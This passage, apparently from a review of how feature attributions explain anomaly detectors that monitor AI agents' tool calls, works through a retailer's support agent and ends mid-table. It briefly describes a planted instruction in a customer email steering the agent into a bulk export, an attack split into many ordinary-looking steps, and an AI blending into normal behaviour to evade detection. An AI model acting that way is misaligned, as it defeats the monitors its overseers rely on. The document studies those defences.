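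A more stable feature list can be further from the one the full background gives. Hwang and colleagues also tried replacing the background with a few cluster centres, a common shortcut, and the results varied much less. But for a decision tree, the top three features differed from those given by the full background by more than their threshold in 89% of comparisons when they used cluster centres, and in 6% when they used random samples.

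### Disagreement between methods, and between tests of them

Psychoula et al. (2021), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, listed the ten most important SHAP features of one case for several fraud detectors. The isolation forest's list shared five features with an autoencoder's and four with the list for a logistic regression, which was trained on labels. Different detectors can respond to different features, so this doesn't show that any list was unfaithful. A fair comparison of attribution methods has to use the same forest. The tests on glass samples did this, and Local-DIFFI and SHAP usually agreed on the top feature and disagreed on the second. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approach for Unsupervised Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2021), a study of rotating machinery, describes the two methods' results as comparable.

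Researchers need a measure of faithfulness to find out which method is right. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (Diop, 2026) used a common one on 33 datasets. The test replaces a flagged case's features with their median values, from the largest attribution to the smallest, and records how quickly the anomaly score falls. It then restores the features in the same order and records how quickly the score recovers. Both changes should be fast if the attribution is faithful. The result runs from −1 to 1.

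An attribution read directly from the splits of an isolation forest, weighted by depth, scored 0.031, barely above the −0.004 of a random list. SHAP scored 0.515, but on a different detector, the one Diop was proposing. The low score is therefore evidence against methods that resemble Local-DIFFI, but it leaves TreeSHAP on isolation forests untested. It may also make the attribution look worse than it was. An ordinary action scores around 0.5 on an isolation forest's usual scale, so replacing everything unusual about the export would reduce its score by only about a third. If Diop used that scale, even a perfect attribution would have scored well below 1.

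Other measures might have ranked the methods differently. Shanklin and colleagues built a small four-feature model that gives one case a score of 20, then compared three attributions for that case using three published measures. Infidelity is the average squared gap between each feature's attribution and the change in the score when that feature is replaced. Sufficiency is the drop in the score when only the two top-ranked features are kept, and comprehensiveness is the drop when those two are removed.

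| Attributions for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution ranks first on one measure, and any two measures rank some pair of attributions in opposite orders. The first attribution matches the effect of each single replacement perfectly, yet its top two features alone produce only 1 of the 20 points. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the measures test different claims, so the choice between them must depend on how people will use the explanation. For example, a reviewer might plan to check the top two features and approve the export if both have innocent causes. Comprehensiveness suits that plan because, if the score stays high without those features, the reviewer has something else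 to check.

### The impossibility results

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers every method, including SHAP, that is complete (the shares add up to the difference from the baseline) and linear (a feature with no interactions gets the same share as it would alone). A user who relies on such a method to infer how a model responds to changes near a given case may do no better than guessing.

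The proof keeps the model's behaviour the same near the case and changes it further away, where some of the background lies. Suitable changes can give the feature's share any value. Two models can therefore have the same attribution even though one's output rises with the feature and the other's falls.

The theorem requires a feature that can vary continuously around the case, a background that extends beyond that neighbourhood, and a class of models rich enough to include the altered ones, such as neural networks. It doesn't directly apply to an isolation forest, whose output changes in steps and whose trees must come from the training data, so nobody can reshape it freely. The experiments also used neural networks, on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP was close to guessing in almost all tests of whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive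 to that feature.

Even so, a feature's share differs from its local effect in the export, too. The record count has a share of −3.5, but no split value lies above 900, so reading 3,900 records instead of 4,000 would not change the score. A reviewer might wrongly infer from the large share that a slightly smaller export would look less suspicious.

*Sum-of-Parts* plays down the theorem, arguing that nobody should expect a linear summary to capture a very complicated model. That is only partly fair, because Bilodeau and colleagues also found that the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction for more than a quarter of the curves in a family of simple one-variable curves.

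Another objection to Shapley values is that they can be larger for an irrelevant feature than for a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that this happens for some yes-or-no functions, with any number of variables. The paper counts a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of feature values that guarantees the model's prediction, whatever values the other features take. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds that a relevant feature can get a Shapley value of exactly zero.

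An invented example shows how an attribution can fail to match the detector's behavior. The detector uses two features, the type of action and the time of day. It gives every export a depth of 4. It gives deletions a depth of 3 by day, when they are rare, and 7 at night, when a clean-up job makes them routine. All four combinations are equally common in the background, so the average depth is 4.5. For an export by day, revealing the type first lowers the average depth from 4.5 to 4, and revealing it second raises the average from 3.5 to 4. The type's share is the average of these two changes, which is zero. The time of day gets a share of −0.5, although exports have the same depth by day and at night.

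There seems to be no independent published reply to this criticism, but a defender of Shapley values could say that they measure something other than relevance. A feature's share is its average effect across the comparisons with the background, and the time of day does matter for deletions. Relevance depends on which values guarantee the output, so the proof refutes Shapley values only for people who read them as measures of relevance. Reviewers may well read them that way, since "why did the detector flag this?" sounds like a question about what was enough to cause the alarm.

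The original proof concerned functions with two possible outputs. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism to numerical outputs. It counts a set of feature values as sufficient if fixing them keeps the output within a chosen distance of the original. That version could apply to anomaly scores. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports the same faults in practical decision trees, so they also occur outside functions built as counterexamples. How often they occur in isolation forests is unknown.

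Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the question first, then running the model on changed inputs to answer it. Suppose the system pauses any call that scores above 0.6. Sending the same 4,000 records to the company's server gives a depth of 8 and a score of 0.58, so the detector would have let the export through. Keeping the new address but moving as many records as a typical nightly job gives a depth of 4.5 and a score of 0.74, so it would still have paused the call. Each answer comes from an explicit comparison and takes one run of the forest. The developer has to change duplicate columns together, because lowering the record count alone would leave a 2,600-kilobyte file in the row.

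## Does the attribution point at what is abnormal?

Suppose the customer-support agent reads 40 customer records, which is ordinary, but attaches a spreadsheet of supplier contracts to its reply. The call sends 2,600 kilobytes instead of the usual 26 for 40 records. The abnormal column is the file size, but a detector that has learned how record counts and kilobytes go together may react to the mismatch between them. A faithful attribution, one that describes the detector correctly, would then give part of the score to the record count, which is normal, and send the reviewer to the wrong column.

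### How an ordinary feature gets part of the blame

In *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025) studied this problem with sensors, any of which an attacker might have altered. Their anomaly score is the negative logarithm of the readings' probability density under normal conditions, so unlikely readings score high. They compared two ways to decide whether an attacker had altered a particular sensor. One checks whether the sensor's Shapley value exceeds a threshold, and the other checks the anomaly score of that sensor's reading alone.

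If the sensors are independent, the two tests are identical. The joint density of independent readings is the product of their separate densities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Revealing a reading therefore adds the same amount to the score whichever other readings are already known, and the Shapley value, which averages these additions, equals that amount. In simulations of 20 million cases per setting, the two tests had the same error rate in all 12 settings. The solo score also takes much less computation, because it doesn't require a score for every group of sensors.

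The result was very different when Blum and colleagues simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8 and altered only the second. As the alteration grew, the probability that the Shapley test wrongly flagged the first sensor approached one. The solo test's false-alarm rate for the first sensor stayed flat, because that test doesn't use the second sensor's readings.

A short calculation shows why. Let both features have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The first has its average value, x₁ = 0, and someone has altered the second to x₂ = a. Without its constant terms, the score is

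(x₁² + x₂² − 2ρx₁x₂) / (2(1 − ρ²))

where ρ is the correlation, here 0.8. For a single feature the score is x²/2.

| What is known | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| First feature (normal) | 0 |
| Second feature (altered) | 0.5a² |
| Both | 1.389a² |

Revealing the normal feature adds nothing if it comes first and 0.889a² if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.444a². Revealing the altered feature adds 0.5a² if it comes first and 1.389a² if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.944a². The normal feature therefore accounts for 32% of the total.

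The first feature contributes to the score because the detector models the two features as positively correlated. When the second feature equals a, the predicted value of the first is 0.8a, with a standard deviation of 0.6. A value of 0 is ordinary for the first feature on its own, but it is 1.33a standard deviations from that prediction. The feature's contribution to the score therefore grows with the square of a and eventually passes any fixed threshold.

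Ranking the features would have worked better than using the threshold. In this example, the normal feature's share of the total is always ρ²/2, which is 45% at a correlation of 0.95 and never more than half, so the altered feature still has the larger share.

A defender of the Shapley value could reply that the abnormality does lie in the pair. Suppose the first feature is 1.5 standard deviations above average and the second is 1.5 below. About 13% of normal readings lie at least that far from the average, so neither would attract attention alone. But with a correlation of 0.8, a pair at least this unlikely turns up about once in 77,000 cases. The two solo scores add up to 2.25, while the joint score is 11.25, so the solo test would miss 80% of the joint score.

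That reply defends the detector well, but it doesn't help someone reading a bar chart. For the spreadsheet call, a chart with 68% on file size and 32% on record count suggests that the agent sent a large file and also read too many records. The reviewer might look for a mass lookup that never happened. A Shapley interaction would be less misleading here because it would assign 0.889a² to the pair, 0.5a² to file size and nothing to record count.

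The attribution also depends on the background. Blum and colleagues score each group of features by its own density, which takes the correlation into account. Applied to the same score, the marginal averages of interventional TreeSHAP give the normal feature a share of −0.5, however large a becomes, and the altered feature gets the rest. Random values of the first feature fit the altered second feature no better than its real value does, so the real value doesn't raise the score. This result requires the first feature to be exactly at its average. If it were one standard deviation below average and the second feature were five above, the first would get 14% of the total with marginal averages and 37% with the densities.

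No one seems to have published this test for isolation forests. An ordinary forest splits on one column at a time and would probably isolate the spreadsheet call mainly by its file size. The record count could still receive some of the attribution, because once a split has grouped the call with others that have large files, most of the calls in that group have high record counts and 40 is unusual.

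### Explaining the prediction instead of the deviation

Some detectors predict one column from the others and raise an alarm when the real value is far from the prediction. A model might predict 0.65 kilobytes per record, which gives 26 kilobytes for the spreadsheet call. Idé and Abe (2023) proved in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* that three popular attribution methods are "deviation-agnostic", meaning that they cannot explain the gap between such a prediction and the real value.

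Shapley shares of the prediction divide up the predicted 26 kilobytes, so they would be the same whether the call really sent 26 kilobytes or 26,000. Explaining the prediction minus the real value doesn't change the shares, because the real value is a constant and cancels when the Shapley formula subtracts one term from another. Integrated gradients adds up the model's slopes on a straight line from a reference case to the case in question, and subtracting a constant leaves every slope unchanged. LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions around the case, and the constant only shifts that model's intercept.

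Idé and Abe illustrated this with two test points that had the same inputs and a prediction of 0, but actual values of +1 and −1. Every existing method they tried gave both points the same attribution, although the points deviated from the prediction in opposite directions.

Their alternative, likelihood compensation, comes from Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation*. It asks how the inputs would have to change for the real value to look normal. For inputs x, a real value y and a model f, it looks for the correction δ that minimises

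[y − f(x + δ)]² / (2σ²) + (λ/2) Σδᵢ² + ν Σ|δᵢ|

The first term measures how far the corrected prediction is from the real value, relative to the model's usual error σ. The other two keep the corrections small and few, and the developer sets their weights λ and ν. Each feature's correction is its attribution. For the spreadsheet call, the attribution would be slightly under 3,960 extra records, because 4,000 records would account for a file of that size. Both papers applied the method to a model of a building's energy use and report that feedback from experts confirmed it was useful.

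An explanation such as "This file would be normal for 4,000 records" is easier to act on than a share of a score. But the method can only correct the inputs, so it attributes the whole deviation to the record count, even though the record count was right and the file size was wrong. Idé and Abe allow for ordinary noise in the real value (here, the file size), but if its error goes far beyond that, they regard the attribution problem as ill-posed for any method.

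The proof covers only attributions of a regression model's output, or of that output minus the real value, so it doesn't show that Shapley values ignore the anomaly in general. If the developer squares the difference, as many anomaly scores do in effect, the real value y no longer cancels. Raising the prediction from p to q changes the squared difference by q² − p² − 2y(q − p), which depends on y. An isolation forest's score measures how unusual the whole row is and has no separate real value, so the proof doesn't apply to the attributions of the export.

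### A Shapley value designed for anomaly scores

Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, kept the Shapley formula and changed what stands in for an unknown feature. Their value function is

v(S) = the lowest anomaly score of any nearby case that has the same values for the features in S

If only the record count of 4,000 is known, their method searches for the destination, file size and hour that would make 4,000 records look as normal as possible, instead of averaging over other destinations. Whatever score remains must be due to the record count, because the other features were chosen to make the score as low as possible.

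A separate search for every group of features would take too long, so the practical version runs one search with nothing known and one for each single feature, then averages the results to fill in the larger groups. It also penalizes moving far from the original case. The searches follow the slope of the score, so the method doesn't directly suit an isolation forest, whose score changes in steps.

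To test it, Takeishi and Kawahara took normal cases from six datasets, shifted one randomly chosen feature by one to two standard deviations (or flipped it, if it was yes-or-no), and checked how high each method ranked that feature. They did this 100 times for each dataset and method. The results below are for one of their four detectors, a Gaussian mixture, which models normal data as a blend of bell curves. The measure is the average of 1 divided by the altered feature's rank, so a rank of first counts as 1 and a rank of second counts as 0.5. The "random order" column shows the expected average if the features were ranked at random.

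| Dataset (features) | Random order | Each feature alone | Kernel SHAP, cluster centres | Kernel SHAP, nearest cases | New value function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid (6) | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Breast cancer (9) | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Network attacks (10) | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Lymph nodes (59) | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Musk molecules (166) | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
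| Heart rhythm (274) | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

The new value function came first on four of the six datasets but last on the network attack data. Standard Kernel SHAP, with eight cluster centres as its background, barely beat a random order on the thyroid data. Replacing the centres with the eight training cases nearest to the altered case raised its result from 0.25 to 0.84 on the musk data but lowered it from 0.78 to 0.09 on the lymph data. Changing only the background can therefore raise or lower the result as much as changing the method.

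The single-feature column is a check on the advice to score each feature alone. Scoring features alone did best on the breast cancer and network data but was close to useless on the musk data. This is probably because a shift of one or two standard deviations often leaves a feature within its own normal range, so the shift can be detected only from the feature's relation to the others.

The new value function does not remove the problem with correlated features either. If there is no limit on how far the search can go, the two-feature example gives the same four scores as before, and the normal feature again gets 32%. Takeishi and Kawahara accept a limit of this kind. They think strictly locating the anomalous features requires a physical or causal model of the system, and that attributions offer only partial clues.

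### Tests on isolation forests

The results for isolation forests range from perfect to no better than chance. *Interpretable Anomaly Detection with DIFFI* trained a forest on 1,000 points with six features, four of them pure noise. The test used 300 new outliers that were abnormal in the first feature, the second or both. Local-DIFFI and SHAP each ranked the abnormal feature or features highest for every outlier the forest detected. The test was easy, though, because the noise was independent of everything else and the anomalies in the training data lay up to ten times as far from the centre as the normal points.

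Diop also used synthetic anomalies whose abnormal features were known, but the result was very different. Diop's attribution, which is read off the forest's splits, ranked an abnormal feature above a normal one with probability 0.498 on one test set and 0.499 on the other, where guessing gives 0.5. The weighting probably explains this. Diop's attribution gives more credit to splits near the root, but the forest picks features at random, so each feature appears there about equally often whatever the case looks like. Local-DIFFI and ExIFFI give more credit to short paths and uneven splits, which do depend on the case.

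Arcudi and colleagues tested feature rankings for whole datasets, again with six features and known anomalies. Most methods ranked the abnormal features perfectly on most of the datasets. The exception was a dataset whose anomalies were abnormal in only one feature. ExIFFI with an ordinary isolation forest scored 0.35 out of 1 on it, the score for ranking that feature last. DIFFI scored 1 when the training data included anomalies and 0.63, the score for ranking the feature second, when it didn't. ExIFFI with extended isolation forests, which use slanted splits, scored 1 in both settings.

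The fault may lie with the detector rather than the attribution. The ordinary forest hardly detected those anomalies. Its average precision was 0.09 to 0.10, about what random flagging would achieve when 9% of the cases are anomalies. Each anomaly was unusual in only one of its six columns, and the other five were more ordinary than those of a typical normal point. If the abnormal feature barely affects the detector's score, a faithful attribution cannot rank that feature first. A test with known abnormal features therefore measures the detector and the attribution together, and a bad result does not show which one failed.

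Another of their checks can't show whether a method points at the abnormal feature, because it uses only the sum of each case's importance figures, not how the method divided that sum among the features. They compared these sums with the anomaly scores and took the correlations, mostly above 0.9, as evidence that the explanations work. On the dataset where ExIFFI ranked the abnormal feature last, the correlation was still about 0.75.

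Real data seldom come with a reliable record of which features are abnormal. Even for the glass samples described earlier, the DIFFI paper expects barium and aluminium to stand out, while Arcudi and colleagues expect barium and potassium. ExIFFI ranked barium first and potassium second, which they took as confirmation. But their own plot of the samples shows that some of the window glass deviates in potassium and the headlamp glass does not, so potassium's high rank is hard to count as a success, even though it matches their expectation.

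They left SHAP out of these comparisons, so the study can't show whether ExIFFI finds abnormal features more reliably than SHAP does.

### When the wrong feature exposes a bad detector

An attribution that points at the wrong feature can be useful to the person who maintains the detector. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) gives the example of a photograph of wood stained with liquid. The detector correctly gave the image a high anomaly score, but the attribution highlighted the stripes of the wood grain, which run through the whole picture, instead of the stain. The score was based on the wrong feature, so the detector could easily fail on another piece of wood.

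Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its master's reactions. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) found it in a detector of horse pictures. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the collection had a watermark in the lower left corner, and the detector's heatmaps highlighted that corner instead of the horse. A developer who sees such a heatmap can remove the watermarks and retrain the detector.

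The watermark was a flaw in the data, but more or cleaner data won't always help. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) examined several popular types of detector and found the effect widespread. They traced it mainly to the detectors' structure, which kept them from responding to the relevant features even with vast amounts of data. They suggest combining different types of detector so that their weaknesses cancel out.

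These examples come from images, but an isolation forest has structural blind spots too, such as a destination column that held only zeros during training. The retailer's developer could look for them by changing one column in each of several ordinary past actions and recording which column the attribution ranks first. If changing the destination never raises its rank, the developer can check whether the change affects the score. The fault is in the detector if the score stays the same, and in the attribution if the score rises.

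The developer can do this because they made the change and know the right answer. Likewise, anyone looking at the stained wood could see the stain. A reviewer with one paused call has no known answer to check the list against. If the list puts the hour of the day first for the 4,000-record export, the reviewer can't tell whether the detector has picked up an irrelevant pattern in the agent's schedule or whether the hour is the one clue everyone else has overlooked.

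## An unusual action and a wrong action

Suppose the list for the 4,000-record export is faithful and names the right features. The reviewer still has to decide whether to block the call, and could easily reason from the list that, because the record count and new destination make the export rare, they are also reasons to block it.

The conclusion follows only if, for this agent, rarity in those two features indicates harm or a lack of permission. The attribution can't establish this premise, because an isolation forest is trained without labels for which past actions were wrong. The premise may also hold for one feature but not another. A thief needs somewhere to send stolen records, so a new destination is some evidence of theft, while an unusual hour may only mean that the agent had a backlog. The record count matters because a large export does more damage if it is wrong, even if large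 exports are no more likely to be wrong than small ones.

*ProvAgent* (2026), a system that investigates intrusions with several language-model agents, includes a warning about this gap in its analyst agent's prompt. The analyst compares a suspicious item with the most similar benign one, but according to the prompt, a mismatch "does NOT automatically indicate anomaly". The analyst should raise the alarm only if the differing behaviour is itself anomalous, and it still has to work out what makes behaviour anomalous in that stronger sense.

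The word "anomaly" makes it easy to miss the difference between an unusual action and a wrong one. *Agent System Operations* (2026) counts unauthorised tool calls and actions beyond an agent's privileges as anomalies, so its use of the word already implies a judgement. *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) calls a step anomalous if correcting it would turn a failed task into a successful one, however common the step is. A reviewer who sees "anomaly" on a screen could easily assume that the action has already been judged, when the detector has only measured how rare it is.

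### Four cases

| Action | Flagged? | Top of the list | Wrong? | Where the deciding fact lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter-end export that a manager ordered | Yes | Record count, new destination | No | The manager's request |
| The same export, prompted by a planted instruction | Yes | Record count, new destination | Yes | The customer's email |
| Sending out a home address without an identity check | No | No list | Yes | The company's rules |
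| 100 lookups of 40 records each, all for one recipient | No | No list | Yes | The total across sessions |

The quarter-end export looks rare partly because of when the developer collected the training data. A baseline of two to four weeks, the length AWS recommends, usually contains no quarter-end, and even a full year of data would contain only four.

The agent has technical permission for both exports, so the difference is whether someone entitled to request the export did so. Logs often don't record this. Wang and colleagues found that logging systems record permissions less consistently than inputs, results and timings. Software can observe a tool call directly, but a developer has to set up the log to link the call to the permission for it.

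The home addresses cause the opposite problem. If the agent skips the identity check in 98% of these calls, the few calls where it follows the rule are the unusual ones. A fixed rule that withholds the address until the agent has done the check would catch every violation. The experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that escape human control, considered anomaly detection the most practical way to find new kinds of threats. But they described its record in cybersecurity as mixed, and hand-written signatures of known threats have historically worked better. One expert warned that a sufficiently advanced AI could blend into normal behaviour.

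Each of the 100 lookups reads 40 records and sends about 26 kilobytes, which is ordinary for this agent, but together they send 4,000 records to one recipient. *Skynet* (2026), a detector for whole workflows, assumes an attacker who can spread a malicious plan over several agents so that each step looks acceptable by itself. The retailer's developer could add a column that counts the records sent to the same recipient in the past week. The forest could then flag the later lookups, and the attribution could rank that column first, but only because the developer had anticipated the scheme.

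A step can also be ordinary in general but wrong for the task at hand. *TraceAegis* describes a clinic's agent that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department through a familiar sequence of tool calls. To catch such errors, it checks each run against rules summarised from normal runs, in addition to checking the order of the calls. Its F1 scores were 0.93 on healthcare tasks and 0.96 on procurement tasks, but nearly a fifth of the runs in its dataset were abnormal. Wrong actions are probably much rarer in normal use, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

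### How often a flagged action is wrong

Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are wrong. The detector flags 8 of those 10 and 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not wrong | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| Total | 107.9 | 9,892.1 | 10,000 |

About 108 actions reach the reviewer, and 8 of them, or 7.4%, are wrong. A flag raises the chance that an action is wrong from 0.1% to 7.4%, but more than nine in ten flagged actions are still fine. Catching all 10 wrong actions would only raise the share of flagged actions that are wrong to 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 44%.

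People who overlook how rare wrong actions are commit the base-rate fallacy, which Stefan Axelsson applied to intrusion detection in 2000. Specialists still make this mistake. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes models that look for malicious commands among ordinary ones. The models produced far more false alarms than their developers had expected, and the developers later traced this to the base rate. They preferred having analysts sift through the false alarms to using stricter models, which could miss real attacks.

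Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, is more concerned about that workload. At the rate he uses, 12 alerts per analyst per hour, the 108 flags would take one analyst nine hours. He also rejects accuracy as a measure, because it gives correctly ignored harmless events the same weight as detected attacks. The accuracy of the detector in the table is about 99.0%, while a detector that never flagged anything would score 99.9%.

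Test results can overstate how often alarms will be correct if attacks are rarer in use than in the test. In the *AegisUI* test, where a quarter of the payloads were attacks, 76% of the isolation forest's alarms were correct. If only 1 payload in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates. The random forest's share of correct alarms would drop from 98% to about 13%.

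A 7.4% chance that an action is wrong can still justify blocking it. There are about 12.5 harmless flagged actions for every wrong one, so blocking them all is worthwhile if letting a wrong action through does more than 12.5 times as much harm as stopping a harmless one. That could well be true of an export of customer records, but it is unlikely for a message with an unusual greeting.

Suppose the system attaches a perfectly faithful attribution to every flag. It still flags the same 108 actions, of which 8 are wrong and 100 are harmless. The attributions are equally accurate for both groups.

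The figure changes only if the list leads the reviewer to a further fact. For example, a list with the new destination at the top might prompt the reviewer to look up the address in the company's register of approved storage. Suppose 7 of the 8 wrong actions and 5 of the 100 harmless ones involve unregistered addresses. An action that fails this check has a 7-in-12 (58%) chance of being wrong. The evidence comes from the register, so a company that required the lookup for every flagged export would get the same result without an attribution. The list is more useful when flags have many causes and the reviewer has to choose which check to make.

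### Does an attribution add information?

A program computes an attribution from the action's features, the detector and the background data. Someone who already has all three could compute it too, so it seems to add nothing. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a version of this argument. Let X be the features, Ŷ the model's output and Z an explanation computed from them, and let R be the best expected result that an ideal reasoner can achieve with the information in brackets. Then

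R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The ideal reasoner knows how features and outputs relate to the truth, which here is whether the action was wrong. The proof uses a 1953 theorem by David Blackwell. If a person can produce one signal from another without knowing the truth, the derived signal cannot lead to better decisions than the original. Z is derived in this way, so the ideal reasoner can ignore it.

If this argument were a reason to remove attributions, it would also be a reason to remove the anomaly score. Guo and colleagues also show that R(X, Ŷ) = R(X) when the reasoner has all the model's inputs, so the score would be as redundant as its explanation. They conclude that anyone who expects explanations to help must believe that people fall short of the ideal.

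Reviewers fall short, most obviously because their attention is limited. Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of imperfect decision-maker. One works from a blurred version of the features, like a reviewer who skims the row and doesn't notice that the destination is new. The other knows the right probabilities but chooses badly, perhaps for lack of time. An explanation could help either.

A reviewer may also not know what is normal for this agent. The number 4,000 means little to someone who doesn't know that the agent almost never reads more than 60 records. The proof assumes that the ideal reasoner already knows what is normal. A real reviewer can learn some of this from the attribution, but might learn more from a plain note that the largest previous export had 900 records.

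A new reviewer who learns that exporting 4,000 records is unusual still can't tell from this whether unusual exports tend to be thefts. Guo and colleagues argue that people who don't know how the features or the model's outputs relate to the truth can't benefit from an explanation unless it directly gives them information about the truth, such as the chance that the output is correct. A record of how earlier flags turned out would help, especially if it showed that flags attributed mainly to a new destination were wrong more often than those attributed mainly to the hour.

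The features also limit what any explanation computed from them can achieve. If the manager's export and the thief's have identical feature values, even an ideal reasoner cannot tell them apart. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how much the features could improve decisions, and how well people decide unaided, before testing an explanation.

Some of the benefit of highlighting may not depend on which features are highlighted. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Highlighting words important to the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. Random highlights carry no information about whether a review is deceptive, so they may have helped by making people read more carefully. The task was quite different from approving a tool call, and a reviewer with nine hours of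 flags might not respond the same way.

### Judging an action against its task

To decide whether an action was wrong, and not only unusual, a reviewer needs a standard to judge it against. Wang and colleagues divide nine studies of anomaly detection for agents along these lines. Three use execution-signal detection, which looks for departures from earlier runs or for patterns such as repeated calls that make no progress. An isolation forest belongs in this group. The other six use contextual behaviour monitoring, in which language models typically read the run and judge it against the task's goals, expected behaviour or safety requirements.

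One of these monitors assesses each proposed tool call together with the user's request and the earlier conversation. It could distinguish the manager's export from the thief's if the manager's request was in the log, but not if the manager had given the order by phone. The verdict also depends on the criteria, since the same run may satisfy one set and violate another, as Wang and colleagues point out. The quarter-end export could follow the manager's order exactly and still break the company's privacy policy.

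*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) argues that explanations of agents should cover the whole sequence of actions, because success or failure often depends on how the steps fit together. It describes a "slow failure" in which the early steps look reasonable while the agent's understanding of the situation becomes less accurate, until a final tool call does irreversible damage.

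They tested this on 50 airline customer-service tasks, such as rebooking a flight. A language model read each run without knowing its outcome and marked whether the agent had violated any of six criteria. The agent lost track of the state of the task in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. These percentages fit 19 failures and 31 successes, although the paper reports 22 and 28. The difference did not appear in a second test on 33 web tasks, but only two of those runs succeeded.

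Chaduvula and colleagues then reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no features, trained a simple model to predict success from them, and explained the model with SHAP. The attributions showed which violations mattered most across all the runs, but not where a particular run went wrong. The comparison is lopsided because the six features did not record which step broke which criterion, so no attribution computed from them could have located the step. The experiment is better evidence that a set of features can omit the important part of a run than that attributions always fail when applied to agents.

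A violation did not always lead to a bad result either. The agent used tools incorrectly in 45% of successful runs but only 32% of failed ones, perhaps because most of these errors were minor and it recovered from them.

Attribution can also apply to the run itself. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) presents a benchmark for methods that trace an agent's behaviour to parts of its history, such as user messages, tool results, memory and system instructions. For the stolen records, such a method might point to the planted sentence in the customer's email. That would explain why the agent made the call, whereas TreeSHAP explains why the detector flagged it. Seeing the planted sentence would help the reviewer much more in deciding whether to block the export.

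Google sells a service that finds unusual sessions and judges them. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. The first uses light statistical and machine-learning detectors to pick out unusual sessions, so the service doesn't have to examine everything closely. The second assesses those sessions and gives a verdict with written reasoning. The third examines individual tool calls and their parameters. The service requires logs that include the contents of prompts and responses, so its judgement can draw on facts missing from the retailer's five-column row.

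According to Google's *Agent Platform API* reference, the judges are language models, and each finding contains a text explanation, a probability that it is an anomaly, a severity level and recommendations. Unlike a list of Shapley values, a finding has no field for each feature's share of a score. Google Cloud also scores each flagged session for the likelihood that it contains a "true anomaly", a phrase that distinguishes the final judgement from the initial detection of rarity.

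Even so, the language models judge only the sessions that the light detectors select. If a support agent sends out addresses without an identity check fifty times a day, those sessions may not stand out enough to be selected. The service also analyses logs separately from the running agent to avoid slowing it down, so it could report the 4,000-record export but would not hold the call for a reviewer to approve.

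## Why an inaccurate explanation can convince

A reviewer can judge whether an attribution is plausible but not whether it is faithful, because faithfulness depends on trees the reviewer never sees. An attribution for the 4,000-record export could be only plausible, only faithful, both, or neither.

| | The trees isolated the export mainly by record count and destination | The trees isolated it mainly by the hour |
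|---|---|---|
| The list puts record count and new destination first | Plausible and faithful | Plausible but unfaithful |
| The list puts the hour first | Implausible and unfaithful | Implausible but faithful |

The reviewer knows which row applies but not which column, and the list looks the same in both columns.

Plausibility also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that technical language may convince a layperson while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning behind it. Likewise, an engineer who knows that this agent's exports always run at night might consider the hour an excellent reason to flag one at 2 p.m., while a new reviewer might consider it absurd.

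### Believing that one understands

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested how accurate an explanation has to be for people to learn anything from it. They asked 200 people to predict which of two classes a simulated AI would assign to a curve. Each curve was a random walk with a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) added at a random place. The walk had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could hardly pick out the deciding one by eye. Coloured highlights that looked like a feature attribution marked where it was.

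In the group with the most accurate explanations, the highlighted stretch matched the bump that decided the AI's answer. For the other three groups, Baer and colleagues shifted the highlight so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the bump. All participants practised on 20 curves, seeing the AI's answer after each one, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback.

| Correctness of the highlights | People | Mean accuracy | People who could name the AI's rule |
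|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 4 |
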